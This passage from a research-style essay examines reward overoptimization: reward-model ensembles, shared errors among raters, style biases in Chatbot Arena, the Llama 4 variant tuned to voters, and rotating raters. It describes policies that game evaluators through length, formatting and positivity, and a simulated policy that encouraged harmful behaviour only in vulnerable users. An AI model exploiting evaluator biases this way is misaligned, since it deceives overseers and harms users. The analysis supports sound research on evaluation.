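To imitate human disagreement, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then applied best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. When the ensemble's scores were averaged, the gold score eventually fell, because one model's large mistake can pull an average up. It did not fall under the two cautious rules. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to 70 to 75% over single reward models, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

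In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and used the lowest score. This worked about as well as three separate models and required less computation.

In both experiments a gold model defined the truth. Coste and colleagues also took their labels from it, so apart from the random flips, the labels contained no mistakes for the reward models to learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. They could then build some ensembles whose members differed from the start of training and others whose members differed only in the last stage.

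More varied ensembles of reward models gave better results. On Reddit summaries, policies using a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in the last stage of training and 90% for ensembles whose members differed from the start.

But every member of the more varied ensembles shared certain weaknesses, and training exploited them. After training, about 50% of chatbot answers were in list form, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the goal was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

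Some of these weaknesses came from the networks rather than from people. Preferred and rejected answers in the human data used lists equally often, so the labels did not favor lists. The data did slightly favor longer summaries and copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about familiar outputs but can all extrapolate to unfamiliar ones in the same wrong way.

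The measured damage also depended on the judge. One judge, the larger reward model, was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The other, a language model that was not trained on those data, found more cases in which further optimization made the outputs worse.

### Why raters' scores cannot reveal a shared error

If all the raters overrate an output, their agreement looks like evidence that it is good. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two cases. Leaving aside constant differences in strictness, write the score from judge j as

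rⱼ = q + eⱼ

where q is the output's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Now add any amount h to the quality and subtract the same h from every judge's error. All the scores stay the same. Suppose three raters give an answer 7, 8 and 9. Its quality could be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or it could be 4, with errors of 3, 4 and 5. The raters disagree equally in both cases, so measuring their disagreement doesn't help either.

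A developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality, but mistakes in that measure can look like an error that all the raters share. If an expert scores an answer 2 points too low, every rater appears to have scored it 2 points too high. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the raters' errors. The developer calculates the raters' errors against each measure separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of results, so that the measures' own errors average out.

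Finding two such measures may be difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared two language-model judges from different families and found that the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

They also tested ensembles of up to five model judges on 120 mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, the judges chose among 32 candidate answers. Using all five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge and reduced how much the judges overrated their choices. No other way of combining the scores picked significantly more correct answers than the plain average. This is consistent with Coste and colleagues, who found the average inadequate only with noisy labels and much more search. The test was also weak, because the model writing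 the candidate answers got only 3% of them right.

### The floor that averaging cannot pass

Suppose each rater's error has variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. Each error then has a shared part with variance r·s² and a personal part with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging over J raters leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the personal part by J. The variance of the average error is

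s²(r + (1 − r)/J)

For r = 0.2 and s² = 1, this gives:

| Raters J | Variance of the average error | Equivalent number of independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2008 | 5.0 |

Going from one rater to ten removes 72% of the variance, but the next 990 raters remove only another 8%. No pool can get the variance below 0.2, so even a million raters would be no better than five independent ones. Variety helps only if it reduces r, the correlation between raters' errors. Recruiting more people with similar backgrounds and the same instructions doesn't reduce it.

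A low correlation between raters' errors on ordinary outputs can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose one output in a hundred has a feature that makes every rater overrate it by 3 points, and raters' personal errors have a variance of 1. The correlation between two raters' errors is then only about 0.08. If training puts the feature into every output, every rater overrates every output by 3 points, yet the correlation drops to zero because the shared error no longer varies between outputs.

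### How correlated people's errors are

The pilot for Wen and colleagues' programming task allows a rough estimate, from the correlations of 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between a verdict and true correctness. If correctness were all that the evaluators' verdicts had in common, the verdicts would have a correlation of about 0.49², or 0.24. Removing the part that correctness explains leaves a correlation of

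(0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.51

At that level, any number of evaluators would be worth at most two independent ones. The estimate comes from one small pilot on one kind of task, and evaluators with more varied training might share fewer errors. For comparison, Afrin and Shihab estimate that four of their model judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Other evidence shows which kinds of answers some shared errors favor. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Giving accuracy and other qualities separate scores improved language models' evaluations but did not significantly improve those of crowdsourced raters.

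### What millions of votes reward

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the largest public test of whether a big, varied pool of raters resists exploitation. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one, for a tie or for neither before the site reveals the models' names. The pool is international, and by January 2025, 43.5% of prompts were in languages other than English.

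Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that model A beats model B depend on the difference between their strengths, β. In August 2024 its organizers added a correction for style. For answer length, the corrected model is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, rescaled so that different features are comparable, and γ measures how much length affects votes. The published version also includes terms for headers, lists and bold text.

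LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each kind of formatting. If length is measured in standard deviations, being one standard deviation longer raises an answer's chance of winning against an equally strong model from 50% to about 56%. Controlling for length and formatting changed some rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

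Later studies found similar preferences:

- In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller arena, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes.
- Arena's *Sentiment Control* found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.
- *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly Arena votes favored various traits. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11 and confident statements at 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

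So the crowd does reward accuracy, but it also rewards features that a policy can add without becoming more accurate. These preferences are not always errors, since a longer answer may contain more useful information and a list may be easier to read. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, so the correction could penalize a model whose answers are long because they are thorough. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes in a French arena, similarly notes that earlier work could not determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

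### Private testing and the Llama 4 variant

Developers can also select on Arena votes directly. Arena let them test several variants privately and publish a score only for the model they released, which is best-of-n applied to whole models with the public as the judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

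Some of the winner's advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, a difference well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The researchers also simulated private testing and found that testing ten variants could add about 100 points. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a score has a random error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average.

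In the mid-November 2026 list in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the scores were so close that 11 more points would have moved the tenth model up to fourth place, though differences that small may be chance.

Arena says that the bias disappears as new people vote, which is true of the part caused by luck. How fast that part disappears depends on how Arena uses the votes. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000, three fifths of the lucky gain remains, but counting only the new votes removes it immediately. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to test many models and publish only the best score.

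New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from tastes the voters share. Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, but this assumes that voters prefer a model only when it is better. The Llama 4 episode casts doubt on that assumption. Meta promoted its Maverick model with the Arena score of an "experimental chat version," which ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the public version later ranked 32nd. Arena said that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

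Using thousands of strangers as raters therefore did not prevent a model tuned to their tastes from reaching second place. The style correction lowered it to fifth, and Arena's correction for tone and emojis also moved it down. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so the measured style features explain only part of the gap. Nobody published a comparison of how accurately the two versions answered the same prompts, so the episode shows how much approval a developer can gain by optimizing for a large crowd, but not whether the answers became worse.

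Singh and colleagues' training experiment leaves a similar question open. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The table shows how often each version beat Llama 3.1 8B and how it scored on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Wins on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
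|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Performance on Arena prompts improved sharply without any gain in general knowledge. GPT-4o judged the contests, though, and Arena objected that no people took part. The model may also have gotten better at the kinds of requests Arena users make, which would be a real improvement for those users.

### Ways of combining raters

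A pool of human raters could use the same combining rules as an ensemble, but people sometimes disagree for good reasons. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) analyzes 128,317 Arena contests with a model in which users weigh accuracy and style differently, so two users could understand both answers perfectly and still vote differently.

Suppose two equally large groups rate four answers from 0 to 10. The last column subtracts 0.1 times the variance between the group averages.

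| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average | Lower group | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Has a trick that fools only group A | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Meets a real need that only group A has | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Has a trick that fools both groups | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging lets a strong effect on one group outweigh the other group's dislike, so the trick on group A scores higher than the plain answer. Requiring approval from both groups stops this trick, but it also rejects the answer that serves group A well. The trick and that answer get identical ratings, so no rule that uses only ratings can accept one and reject the other. The trick that fools everyone wins under all three rules.

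Taking the lowest score from any individual would be far too strict. If each rater mistakenly rejects a good answer 5% of the time, at least one of 10 raters will reject it 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 will do so 99% of the time. Averaging scores within groups before taking the lowest removes most of these errors. But the developer has to choose the groups, and averaging within a divided group can hide the same problem.

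Requiring agreement across groups also makes exploits harder for optimization to find. If one output in ten fools any given group, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would fool four groups at once. But if one output in 1,000 exploits an error that all people share, at least that many will succeed no matter how many groups are added. Groups beyond the third would then add little protection while continuing to exclude answers that only some people want.

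A developer could avoid this loss by training a separate policy for each group. Each group would then get answers that suit it, but members of other groups would no longer help catch the tricks that work on it.

### When each person sees a different answer

All these rules assume that several people judge the same output. Users usually rate only their own conversations, so the people who could recognize a trick may never see it. Arena has the same limitation, because each voter judges answers to their own prompt. The prompt's language and subject also give a model clues about the voter's tastes.

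An average over users therefore reveals little about a policy that treats them differently, such as the simulated policy that encouraged harmful behavior only in a vulnerable 2% of users. A rule that protects the least satisfied group would not protect these users either, because they rated the harmful advice higher than they would have rated better advice.

Outside raters could review a random sample of conversations. If 2% are harmful, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewers would have to look at conversations individually, because one bad conversation barely changes the average of 150. They would also need to recognize the harm and to know what the user had told the chatbot, which raises privacy problems.

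### Rotating the raters

Rotation means replacing raters over time, whether or not the new ones are more varied. It prevents a policy from learning the habits of particular people. How much this helps depends on the size of the pool. For example, suppose a developer selects the output with the highest average rating from 1,000 outputs. Quality and each rater's error both have a variance of 1, and the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2 between raters.

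| Original raters | Winner's true quality | Overrating by original raters | Overrating by new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 2.96 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Rotating in new raters helps least when the original pool is large. New raters expose most of the error in a choice made by one person, but almost none in a choice made by a thousand. They even overrate the large pool's choice slightly more than the single rater's, because averaging over many raters removes personal errors and gives the error that all raters share more influence on which output wins.

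New raters can also serve as a held-out check. If the regular raters approve of a policy's outputs much more than new raters do, the policy has probably fitted the regular raters' habits, though equal approval does not rule out an error both groups share. Like a test set, the check becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use the same raters to choose between policies, so they need new people each time.

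Experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Dezfouli and colleagues showed that tricks can survive a change of raters. Neither study measured how much of the effect was lost with new raters, which would require giving the same outputs to the raters whose judgments the optimizer had learned from.

Replacing raters also loses what they have learned about the policy's tricks. If raters need to see about 50 outputs before they can recognize a trick, a developer who replaces them after 40 will remove most of them too early. Written instructions can pass on the tricks that experienced raters can describe, but not skills they cannot put into words. A developer could keep experienced raters for training and use newcomers only for the held-out check, so that each check comes from people whose ratings the policy was not trained on.

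Even newcomers may not bring a fresh standard, because many have used similar chatbots elsewhere. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to study how people's standards change, and concludes that they rose. Many models on the site stay fixed while a changing public judges them for months without knowing their names, so a change in their ratings cannot come from changes in the models. Higher standards may not make voters harder to fool.
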